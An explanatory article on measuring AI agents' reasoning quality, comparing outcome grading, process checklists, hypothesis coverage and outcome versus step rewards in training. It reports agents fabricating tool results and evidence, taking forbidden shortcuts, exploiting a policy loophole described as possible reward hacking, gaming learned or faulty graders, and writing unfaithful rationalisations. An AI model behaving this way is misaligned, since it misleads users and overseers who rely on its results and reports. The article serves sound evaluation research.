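# Measuring the reasoning quality of AI agents: planning, evidence retrieval and support for claims

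## How an agent can reach the right verdict by unsound reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It reads a task, then repeatedly calls tools such as a search engine or a database and reads what they return, until it delivers a result. Developers now build agents for investigative work such as settling refund disputes, moderating forums or finding the cause of a software outage. These agents return a verdict, which is their label or decision on the case, and evaluators usually compare it with a reference answer. This comparison is easy, but it doesn't show how the agent reached its verdict. An agent can match the reference even if it guessed, overlooked the one record that settles the case, or relied on evidence it made up. Researchers who study the reasoning quality of agents try to distinguish those runs from competent ones.

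### Basic terms

The trajectory of a run is its full record: the model's written reasoning, its tool calls, their results, and the final report. An outcome score depends only on the verdict, or on the state in which the agent leaves its environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, illustrates this with flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A process score measures how well the agent reached its result, so the grader has to read the trajectory or the report.

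The grader can be a program, a person or another language model. Programs are fast and reproducible but tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. People give the most trustworthy grades but are slow and expensive. A language model that grades against a rubric, called an LLM judge, can handle free text, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate it against human experts. In practice, tests often combine these graders. In the guide's sample test for a support agent, code checks that the refund has gone through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, while an LLM judge checks that the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up.

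An unsound correct verdict is one that matches the reference although the agent's evidence or inference does not justify it.

### A refund request

Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide whether a refund request is legitimate. The agent should consider five hypotheses: customer fraud, account takeover, a parcel lost by the carrier, a wrong item sent by the warehouse, and a billing error. To reach a sound verdict, it needs four records: the order history, the login history, the carrier log and the warehouse note. The carrier lost the parcel, and the carrier log shows it.

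The agent names fraud and loss as possible explanations but tests only fraud. It opens the order history and the login history but cites only the order history in its report. It never opens the carrier log. It answers "legitimate" because the account is old. The evidence supports six of the ten claims in its report, contradicts one, and neither supports nor contradicts the other three.

This run gets full marks on an outcome score because the verdict is right, but the reasoning is poor. An old account may make fraud by its owner a little less likely, but a hijacked account can be just as old, and account age has no bearing on where the parcel went. An agent could also settle on the wrong cause and still score, because the label is "legitimate" whether the cause is loss, a wrong item or a billing error.

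The example is invented, but *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes very similar tests. Agents work in the back office of a simulated shop, where a request can look fraudulent even though records deeper in the system show that it is legitimate.

### Routes to an unsound correct verdict

An agent that knows nothing about a case can still be right by guessing the most common label. The shop's agent could approve every request and be right whenever the customer is honest. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an extreme example in the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of those tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is to change nothing. A trivial agent that returned empty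 responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a milder form of the flaw in the retail tasks, where an empty trajectory satisfies 5 of 115.

An agent can also base a guess on what results are typical. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) examined runs on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of published papers. Some models reported a p-value as "<0.05" without completing the task, since that is what papers usually report.

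The refund agent instead followed a surface cue, a feature that correlates with the right label but has no bearing on the facts of the case. A model can score well using such cues alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark after removing the images. On held-out questions, still without the images, it beat the leading multimodal models and outperformed human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

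Sometimes the model recalls the answer from training. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real bugs in public software, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task text for at least some problems. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the best model with all tools switched off still correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, at least once in four tries. Recall is sometimes the right approach. For example, Anthropic asks who founded Apple to test whether a model refrains from searching when it doesn't need to. But a remembered answer doesn't show that the model can investigate, which it must do to find facts that aren't in any training set, such as what happened to a particular parcel.

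An agent can reach the right verdict when two errors cancel out. Suppose a customer writes 25 days after delivery and the shop allows 30. The agent wrongly believes the limit is 23 days, but it also dates the delivery a week too late, so it counts only 18 days and accepts the request. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step against a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. In some of these, a later, faithful step corrected the error, rather than a second error cancelling it, so the final answer may be sound.

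An agent may also take a prohibited shortcut. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and read two labels off the resulting plot. In a run that Mohl and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.4 instead took the labels from the plotting script's code. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task improperly, and its scoring disqualifies such runs. This shortcut fits the definition of unsoundness less neatly than the other routes do, because the plotting code is decent evidence of what the plot will show and so supports the answer. But the agent did not establish that the scripts run, which was the purpose of the task.

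Finally, an agent can invent evidence. In an example from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a root-cause agent writes that it cannot call its tools, assumes that the log contains a "connection refused" error, and then treats the assumed log as observed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that fabrication was concentrated in runs where the agent retried a failing call at most once. The most harmful faults returned a plausible fragment that the agent did not question. Even DeepSeek, the model that fabricated least, did so in 27.2% of the runs where a tool returned only part of the data.

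A model can score well while inventing its evidence. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and on six standard benchmarks they kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images.

### The arithmetic of luck

How much of an agent's accuracy could come from routes like these? Suppose the agent solves a share s of its cases soundly, and suppose that an unsound run still hits the right label with probability g. If sound runs are always right, then

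accuracy = s + (1 − s)g

and the share of correct verdicts that are unsound is (1 − s)g divided by that accuracy. With s = 0.5 and g = 0.4, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Of those 70 points, 20 come from unsound runs, so about 29% of the correct verdicts are unsound.

That proportion can differ between agents with the same accuracy. The agents below all score 70%, and in each row an unsound run guesses the most common label.

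| Labels in the test | g | Share solved soundly (s) | Correct verdicts that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, equally common | 0.2 | 62.5% | 11% |
| Five, one covering 40% of cases | 0.4 | 50% | 29% |
| Two, equally common | 0.5 | 40% | 43% |
| Two, one covering 60% of cases | 0.6 | 25% | 64% |

Having fewer labels raises g, because a blind guess among K equally common labels is right with probability 1/K. Some benchmarks correct for this. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art, rescales accuracy a to (a − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K). This is the luck formula solved for s, with g set to 1/K.

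Skewed labels raise g further, and the 1/K correction does not account for this. If 90% of refund requests are legitimate, an agent that approves every request it cannot work out has g = 0.9. If its accuracy is 95%, then s = 0.5 and 47% of its correct verdicts come from unsound reasoning. The 1/K correction assumes g = 0.5 for two options, so it would give s = 0.9.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, reports a case where s and g can be counted directly. The model, Qwen3-32B, had to say whether a small table established that exactly one candidate qualified. A field that could change the answer was missing, and one permitted tool call would have supplied it. In 64 such cases the model gave 43 supported answers and 21 unsupported ones, and 11 of the unsupported answers happened to be right. So s was 43/64 and g was 11/21, for an accuracy of 54/64, or 84%, and about one in five of the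 correct answers was right by luck. A g near one half is expected, because Bronder paired every prompt with two hidden versions of the facts, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong. The failure does not affect every model, since in a companion experiment a version of Gemma 4 made the tool call in all 512 of its responses and never gave an unsupported answer.

Outside such a design, g is hard to know. The cases that an agent fails to solve soundly are not a random sample. They may well be the ones where the visible evidence is misleading, which would push g below the rate for blind guessing. Test designers can also lower g on purpose. Sakib and colleagues wrote many of their tasks so that the visible evidence points to the wrong action. *LiveBrowseComp* contains only questions about obscure facts from the 90 days before its construction, which cut the models' success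 without tools to below 2%. Measured rates of unsound success vary accordingly, from 10.7% of passing runs by coding agents in *AgentLens* (2026) to 50–69% of correct answers by small models in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), though the two studies define the failure differently.

### A checklist for the process

If the verdict cannot separate sound runs from lucky ones, an obvious response is to grade the steps. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), from Huawei and University College London, argue for this in their position paper *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*. They worry that in critical applications such as medicine, finance and law, a plausible answer with a fabricated rationale may go unnoticed until it does harm, and that nobody can trace a failure to the component that caused it. Their list of bad behaviours overlaps with the routes above. It covers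 agents that skip required steps, rely on outdated memory, pretend to run a tool, or reason wrongly from what they found.

Their remedy is a compliance checklist. For each task, a human expert writes yes-or-no questions about the steps a careful agent should take, and an LLM judge answers them after reading the whole trajectory. The compliance score is the share of questions answered yes, and a weighted version penalises omitting risky steps more heavily. In one task, the agent must find the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers older than 28 in a certain race. The checklist for this task has twelve questions, including whether the agent looked up the season's calendar, whether it identified the right race, and whether it added up the points with code.

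Three OpenAI models attempted this task. GPT-4.1 found the right answer and met every requirement except the last, because it did the addition itself instead of running code. Its weighted score was 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong because it picked the wrong drivers. The third model, o3-mini, never checked the calendar, made up the next race and pretended to run code. It scored 25 and also failed.

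Steps and answers were also only loosely related in the 15 tasks that Gritta and colleagues took from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GPT-4.1-mini had a weighted compliance of 70.2 and solved five of the tasks, while o3-mini had a compliance of 44.3 and solved six. The study covers only twenty tasks, including five of the team's own, and uses 2025 models, so it is best read as a demonstration that such scoring is feasible. The judging looked promising, since GPT-4.1, the best of the three judges, agreed with human annotators on more than 95% of the checklist questions.

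It is less clear that compliance measures soundness. GPT-4.1 lost points for adding up a handful of numbers without a calculator, but it used the right numbers and got the right sum, so it would be odd to call its verdict unjustified. The paper's defence is that the step was mandatory whether or not it was sensible. That is a fair answer for a regulated workplace, where skipping a step is itself a breach, but it makes the score depend on how well the expert chose the steps. In the refund case, a checklist that omitted the carrier log would have missed the decisive gap.

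### Right, justified, faithful

People who discuss agents' reasoning often treat three questions as one: whether the verdict is right, whether the evidence the agent gathered justifies it, and whether the written reasoning shows how the agent reached it.

A verdict is right if it matches the facts, which a grader checks against a reference answer. It is justified if the information the agent had seen supports it, and a grader can sometimes check this without a reference answer. Bronder did so with a program that tried every possible value of the missing field. If the correct answer changed with the value, the visible information could not support a definite answer, even one that turned out to be right. The refund agent was right without justification, but an agent can also be justified and wrong. This might have happened if the carrier had wrongly logged the parcel as delivered and an agent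 had read all four records and refused the refund.

Reasoning is faithful if the stated reasons are what actually produced the answer. The refund agent's report gives the account's age as its reason. The age may have influenced the model's decision, or the model may have been likely to approve from the start, since most requests are honest, and added the age afterwards as a justification. The report would read the same in both cases. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a well-known example of unfaithful reasoning in which the prompt mentions that a famous professor favours option C. This makes the model more likely to choose C, and it then writes a rationalisation for that choice.

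A trajectory is therefore better evidence about justification than about faithfulness. It records which files the agent opened, so a grader can check a claim against them, but it cannot establish that the written reasoning produced the verdict. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between descriptions that models wrote when given an image and descriptions they wrote without one. *Beyond Task Completion* acknowledges that its audit of behaviour misses flawed inference behind a correct output, and proposes logging the agent's reasoning as well. The log would expose an obviously bad inference, but the refund agent's stated reason may not be its real one. Changing the age of the account and checking whether the verdict changes would be a more informative test for that agent.

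## The case for grading results alone

If the written reasoning may not have produced the verdict, a developer could sensibly ignore it and grade only the result. Users mostly need the result anyway. A customer whose parcel is lost wants the refund and doesn't care which files the agent opened. Code can also often check a result easily. The grader in τ-bench compares the final state of the database with a target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this as an unambiguous criterion of success. To grade the agent's steps, somebody has to decide in advance which sequences of steps are acceptable, and a capable agent may find a good one that nobody foresaw.

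### The flight-booking loophole

Anthropic makes this last argument in its January 2026 guide to agent evaluations. Developers often want to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order. Anthropic found such tests too brittle and concludes that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Its example is a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and so "failed" the test as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the user.

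Anthropic gives the details in the model's system card, the technical report released with it. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, and the grading rubric counted a refusal as the correct response. But the policy also let any passenger change cabin, and let passengers in the higher cabins change flights. Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. In other runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this wasn't a modification. When Anthropic corrected the airline tasks for loopholes and other faults, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The older Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 70% to 77.4%, so the faulty grading had hidden a gap of about ten points between the two models.

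The example supports the argument less than it first appears to. The rubric required a particular result, refusal, and the model lost marks for producing a different one. The fault was therefore in the reference answer, and grading only results would not have prevented it.

It is also debatable whether the solution was better, because it left the customer better off but the airline might have preferred the refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade legitimate, but adds that in other contexts such a workaround could count as reward hacking, which means exploiting a rule or objective in an unintended way. According to the system card, the policy was meant to prevent this outcome, and the behaviour disappeared once the policy ruled out every route to a modification.

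### What the developer guides recommend

Anthropic does not recommend grading results alone. Its guide says that once a coding task has pass-or-fail tests, it is often useful to grade the transcript as well. One of its sample evaluations requires the agent to read the relevant files and run the tests. Anthropic also tells developers to read transcripts, because otherwise they can't know whether their graders work. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such errors and ran the model in a less restrictive software framework.

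For research agents, whose reports seldom have one correct form, the guide suggests three process scores: groundedness (whether the retrieved sources support the claims), coverage (whether the report includes the key facts) and source quality (whether the agent consulted authoritative sources or just the first ones it found).

Google's advice is similar. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) warn developers against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because the model may take an unexpected but correct route. They suggest looser, outcome-based checks, such as an LLM judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem and were safe, though that judge still has to look at the steps. For simple tasks with one best solution, they recommend strict checks. Their sample test asks for the weather in Mountain View and fails any agent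 that answers without searching the web, even if its forecast is right. They value such tests because a developer can't tell from a drop of a few points in a benchmark score whether the agent has started guessing at ambiguous requests or forgetting to run its tests.

### Outcome and step rewards in training

Developers face the same choice when they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step.

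Early evidence favoured scoring the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models, which are trained to score solutions, on mathematics problems. Those trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. The main weakness of final-answer checking was false positives, meaning solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek also tried process rewards but abandoned them for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step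 is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes more resources. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from discovering better ones.

But why would rewarding only answers produce sound reasoning? Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a proof for GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces an attempt according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ. Let s and g be as in the luck formula, but for attempts instead of cases, and let α be the probability that a sound attempt gets the right answer. The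 expected advantages are then

sound attempt: (1 − s)(α − g)/σ

unsound attempt: −s(α − g)/σ

If α is greater than g, training favours sound reasoning on average. With s = 0.5, g = 0.4 and α = 1, the average advantage is about +0.65 for sound reasoning and −0.65 for unsound reasoning.

In this example, however, an unsound attempt that happens to be right gets the same +0.65 as a sound one. Unsound reasoning becomes rarer only because the unsound attempts that fail get −1.53 each. A shortcut that always gives the right answer never receives this penalty, so training does not discourage it.

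The experimental results are mixed. Wen and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards was more likely than its base version to find a correct answer with correct reasoning, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They used a smaller model to judge the reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training LLM judges only to recognise correct answers also made them better at finding faulty steps, although one model lost some of this ability later in training. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors could still matter for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

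Other results are less encouraging. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut the reasoning short at successive points to see whether the model's answer depended on it, and asked a second model to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model in their main experiment, the answer's dependence on the reasoning fell during training in 19 tasks, and the second model's ability to recover the answer fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Adding rewards for both properties raised them without reducing accuracy, so the declines weren't necessary for better answers.

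DeepSeek later qualified its position. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that final-answer rewards don't work for proofs. They trained a verifier to grade whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, but it had the same problem, since it could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing faults in the proof. So they trained another model to check whether the alleged faults existed. By that model's assessment, the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, an improvement that scoring only the verifier's grades would have missed because their accuracy stayed the same.

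The exploitation DeepSeek worried about has occurred in agent training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers. Outcome rewards alone raised its overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a constant process reward lowered the score on three of the four kinds of task, because the model learned to collect process reward through excessive reasoning and redundant tool calls while completing fewer tasks. In the clinical "optimization paradox", a system built from the best-scoring components diagnosed less accurately than a rival, which also suggests that good steps do not ensure good results.

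Zhao and colleagues got the best overall score, 0.447, by phasing out the process reward partway through training. The gain was largest on the longest tasks, where the score was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome rewards alone. This suggests that process rewards help most when the result comes too late to show which actions mattered. For programming tasks, *ReCode* (2025) describes another compromise, which gives credit for good reasoning only if the program passes its tests.

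Outcome rewards are safe only if the checker is sound, as *VeriGate* (2026) states. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training a model against a faulty checker raised the share of its answers that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Exposing luck without reading the trajectory

A defender of outcome grading can reply that better tests would expose lucky agents. The simplest improvement is to run each task several times. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. For each task, the estimate from n trials with c successes is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose k trials. With six successes in eight trials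 and k = 3, that is 20/56, or about 36%.

Repetition works well against random guessing. Suppose again that an agent solves half its cases soundly and always gets those right. In the other half, it either guesses afresh each time, with a 40% chance of success, or applies a fixed shortcut that gives the right label in 40% of cases.

| Trials that must all succeed | Fresh guess each time | Same shortcut each time |
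|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 53% | 70% |
| 5 | 51% | 70% |

As k rises, the guesser's score falls towards 50%, the share of tasks it solves soundly. The shortcut user's score stays the same, because a rule such as "approve if the account is old" gives the same answer on every trial. The do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues tested likewise scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks for any value of k. Repetition also lowers the score of an agent that reasons soundly but sometimes slips, so pass^k measures consistency and tests soundness only indirectly.

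Test designers can also demand a more specific answer. The shop could require its agent to name the cause of the problem and the depot where the carrier last scanned the parcel. The age of the account wouldn't help it find either. But a larger answer space doesn't guarantee a hard test. In one of the tasks used by Zhao and colleagues, the agent selects shots for a trailer and receives a score between 0 and 1 for overlap with the real one. The untrained model scored 0.657, but selecting every available shot would already score 0.478.

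Held-out variants, which neither the model nor its developers have seen, can catch the fixed shortcut. The designer leaves the account's age unchanged but edits the carrier log to show that the customer received the parcel. An agent that relies on the account's age will approve this request too, and fail. The grader still needs only the verdict, but the designer has to suspect the shortcut to write a variant that exposes it.

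### When the result is enough

Outcome grading works best when the agent produces something a program can check. If a repaired program passes thorough tests, it hardly matters that the agent first suspected the wrong file. An investigation, however, may end in one of only two labels, so an agent can reach the right one by luck. Detecting this requires variants of the task or finer labels.

Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of monitoring agents in production. For example, a shop that refunds a dishonest customer may never find out that the customer lied, so it has no reference answer for that case, though it can still check whether the agent opened the carrier log.

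Sometimes a person also has to act on the agent's reasons. The shop may want to claim compensation from the carrier, and "the account is old" won't support the claim. Yu and colleagues point out that legible reasoning helps users locate errors in an answer and decide whether to trust it. In such cases the user needs the reasons too, so a score that leaves them out covers only part of the result.

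The argument from unforeseen paths is sound against tests that require one fixed sequence of actions, but weaker against tests that require the agent to obtain sufficient evidence by any path. The refund agent could have learned that the parcel was lost from the carrier log, a phone call to the carrier or a loss notice forwarded by the customer, and a fair test would accept any of these. It would still fail, because its only evidence was the age of the account. Opus 4.5 would pass such a test, since it had read the rule that permitted the upgrade and reasoned from it.

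## Scoring the plan: did the agent consider the right hypotheses

The refund agent never opened the warehouse note because it never considered that the warehouse might have sent the wrong item. An agent can still come across a useful record by accident, but it may not see why the record matters. The refund agent opened the login history, which could have shown that somebody had hijacked the account, but it looked only for signs of fraud by the customer because it had not considered a hijacking.

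The verdict was correct, so scoring it alone would not reveal these omissions. An evidence score would reflect the agent's failure to open the warehouse note, but the login history would count as found. This is the argument for separately scoring the plan, which consists of the explanations an agent considers and the tests it chooses for them.

### Differential diagnosis and competing hypotheses

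A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors narrow the list with examinations and tests, but sometimes they stop considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis, which is called premature closure. A 2005 study by Graber and colleagues found that premature closure was the most common cognitive factor in diagnostic errors in internal medicine, according to *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing several conditions at once.

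Language models make the same mistake. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that missed a patient's acute leukaemia. It diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in its first step, requested no laboratory tests and listed no alternatives, although its instructions said that the benchmark covered blood diseases. In another case, the model wrote that a lesion had the wrong colour for Kaposi sarcoma and listed lymphoma of the skin as a possibility, but it still wrongly diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma.

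Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, use "premature closure" more broadly, to mean any inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. They removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions, and five frontier models still picked one of the remaining options 55–81% of the time. On 191 adversarial queries written by physicians, the models gave inappropriate answers 78% of the time on average. These rates measure how readily a model commits to an answer, but not how many explanations it considered first, since a model can list every reasonable diagnosis and still choose too early.

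Intelligence analysts have a more formal procedure, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Heuer (1999) describes it in a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for internal use at the CIA. Analysts brainstorm hypotheses in a group whose members have different perspectives, then list the evidence for and against each one. They draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge the diagnosticity of each item of evidence, meaning how well it helps tell the hypotheses apart.

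A likelihood ratio expresses the same idea in numbers:

diagnosticity of evidence E between hypotheses A and B = P(E given A) / P(E given B)

Suppose the carrier log lacks a delivery scan in 90% of cases where the carrier lost the parcel, but in only 5% of cases where the customer received it and is lying. The ratio of these rates is 18, so a missing scan multiplies the odds of loss over fraud by 18. The account's age barely changes the odds of a lost parcel over a wrong item, because its ratio for those two hypotheses is close to 1.

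Heuer also warns that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that someone who never generates the correct hypothesis will not get the correct answer. The second point is true at least when the answer has to name the explanation.

### Hypothesis coverage

Hypothesis coverage is the share of a reference set of explanations that the agent matched:

coverage = reference hypotheses matched / all reference hypotheses

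The standard for a match can be more or less strict. The agent may only have to name the hypothesis, or it may have to test it by looking for relevant evidence. Under the strictest standard, the agent must rule the hypothesis in or out using evidence that distinguishes it from its rivals.

The refund agent named two of the five reference hypotheses, fraud and loss, so its coverage is 40%. It tested only fraud, so its coverage is 20% if only tested hypotheses count. At the strictest level it scores zero, because the age of the account cannot rule out fraud.

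These figures treat all five hypotheses as equally important. An evaluator can instead give each hypothesis a weight and divide the weight of the matched hypotheses by the total weight. The weight could be the probability that the hypothesis is true, or that probability multiplied by the harm of missing it. Suppose 40% of such requests come from lost parcels, 25% from wrong items, 15% each from fraud and billing errors, and 5% from account takeovers. Suppose also that missing an account takeover does ten times as much harm as missing a lost parcel, missing fraud does three times as much, and missing a wrong item or a billing error does the same amount.

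| Level | Equal weights | Weighted by probability | Weighted by probability and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named (fraud, loss) | 40% | 55% | 49% |
| Tested (fraud) | 20% | 15% | 26% |
| Ruled in or out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Account takeover gets 5% of the weight if only probability counts, and 29% if harm counts too. The drawback is that someone has to choose the numbers. *ClinDEF* (2025), a framework for testing clinical reasoning, uses a cruder rule. Its rubric awards up to 10 points for the differential diagnosis. Full marks require at least three reasonable candidates, including conditions that are highly lethal but treatable, ranked by probability and with evidence for or against each. A model gets zero if it doesn't consider the most dangerous explanation, such as a bleed around the brain in a patient with a headache.

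Scoring coverage alone favors agents that list more hypotheses. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, the study of root-cause agents, required each agent to submit three hypotheses about what had gone wrong in a cloud system. One of its two datasets had five types of fault, so an agent that named three types at random would include the right one 60% of the time. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, scored 64% when it received all the alerts at once.

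The usual safeguard is to also measure precision, the share of the agent's own hypotheses that are reasonable. The F1 score combines precision P and coverage C as 2PC/(P + C). Both of the refund agent's hypotheses were reasonable, so its precision is 100% and its F1 is 57%. An agent that listed twenty explanations, including all five good ones, would have perfect coverage but only 25% precision, for an F1 of 40%. F1 penalizes missing and superfluous hypotheses equally, which may be wrong for an investigation. A superfluous hypothesis usually wastes a few minutes, while a missed account takeover could let a thief keep the account.

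An agent can also fill its list by repeating hypotheses. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three separate measures: the share of proposals that fit the observations, the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal, and the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found. Its puzzles are small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. As the number of valid hypotheses grew, models often kept proposing valid ones but found a smaller share of the total, because they returned to the same few.

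Sampling a model repeatedly can add few new hypotheses if it keeps returning to its favourites. Suppose each draw has probability α of being one of K favourites. Chen and colleagues show that N independent draws then yield at most K + N(1 − α) distinct hypotheses on average. If 100 hypotheses fit the evidence and the model has five favourites with α = 0.95, a hundred draws yield at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10 distinct hypotheses on average. The model could therefore score 100% for validity but only 10% for coverage.

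### Reference lists and matching

Evaluators need a reference set before they can calculate any of this. The simplest way to build one is to ask experts which explanations a careful investigator would consider. This works for routine cases such as refunds, where a shop knows what usually goes wrong, but it is expensive if every case needs its own list.

Evaluators can also extract the list from an investigation that people have already finished. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into research trees. Each tree records the subtopics the paper explored, the experiments and their results, and which subtopics depend on earlier ones. GPT-5 Pro extracted the trees and people checked them. The method gives a detailed reference, but a published paper may leave out hypotheses that the scientists considered and dropped.

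Simulated data avoids this problem, because the designer knows the true explanations. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench. Agents receive large tables of invented customers, patients or students and must work out what drives an outcome such as a purchase. The designers planted 351 causal mechanisms across 15 tables. Agents get no hints about which of the 53–65 variables matter or how many mechanisms there are.

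The agent's hypotheses are usually free text, so the grader also has to decide which ones match the reference. Cui converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This takes little compute and is reproducible, but contradictory sentences can have similar embeddings, such as "the carrier lost the parcel" and "the carrier did not lose the parcel". OpenHypBench first compares the structure of two hypotheses, including the variables and the conditions under which the effect holds, and then uses Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether they describe the same mechanism. Several matches to the same planted mechanism count as one.

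Any matching rule also has to set how specific a hypothesis must be. "Something went wrong in delivery" could match both a lost parcel and a wrong item, so a lenient grader might credit the refund agent with two hypotheses for one vague statement. OpenHypBench has a strict rule that a claim about the size of an effect must normally fall within 10% of the true value to count as correct.

### How far agents explore

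InquiTree shows how agents explore when they choose what to investigate. The agent reads a research question, proposes a subtopic and designs a study for it. A program finds the closest match in the tree and returns the result from the paper. The agent can then repeat the study, choose another subtopic or draw its conclusions. Coverage is the share of the tree's subtopics that the agent visits, so it measures directions of inquiry, which are somewhat broader than single hypotheses.

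All the models Cui tested covered less than 40% of the subtopics. GPT-5 did best, covering 35.3% at its lowest reasoning effort. More effort did not help, as coverage was 32.4% at the highest setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest coverage, 26.2%. In the 18 papers Cui released, trees average 6.7 subtopics, so an agent with GPT-5's coverage would explore two or three per tree.

These numbers probably reflect early stopping as much as a lack of ideas. If a proposal does not match any available subtopic, the program gives a hint, and the fourth hint names the next subtopic. Subtopics reached this way still count towards coverage, so an agent could cover a lot of the tree by persisting, even with no good ideas. An agent that drew its conclusions after two studies would score poorly even if its ideas were excellent.

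Cui also scores the agent's conclusions and penalises lucky ones. A judge gives each conclusion from the paper 1 if the agent recovered it, 0.6 if it partly did and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies this mark by the share of the required experimental results that the agent had seen. Any false results that Cui planted to test how agents respond to changed evidence don't count towards this share. If a conclusion rests on four results, a perfect statement of it scores 0.5 when the agent saw two of them and 0 when it saw none and only remembered the conclusion from its training.

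Models with higher coverage tended to reach better conclusions by this measure, but part of that relationship follows from the formula, because an agent that visits more subtopics sees more of the required results. Memory may also help agents plan. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended, as expected if they partly remembered the older ones.

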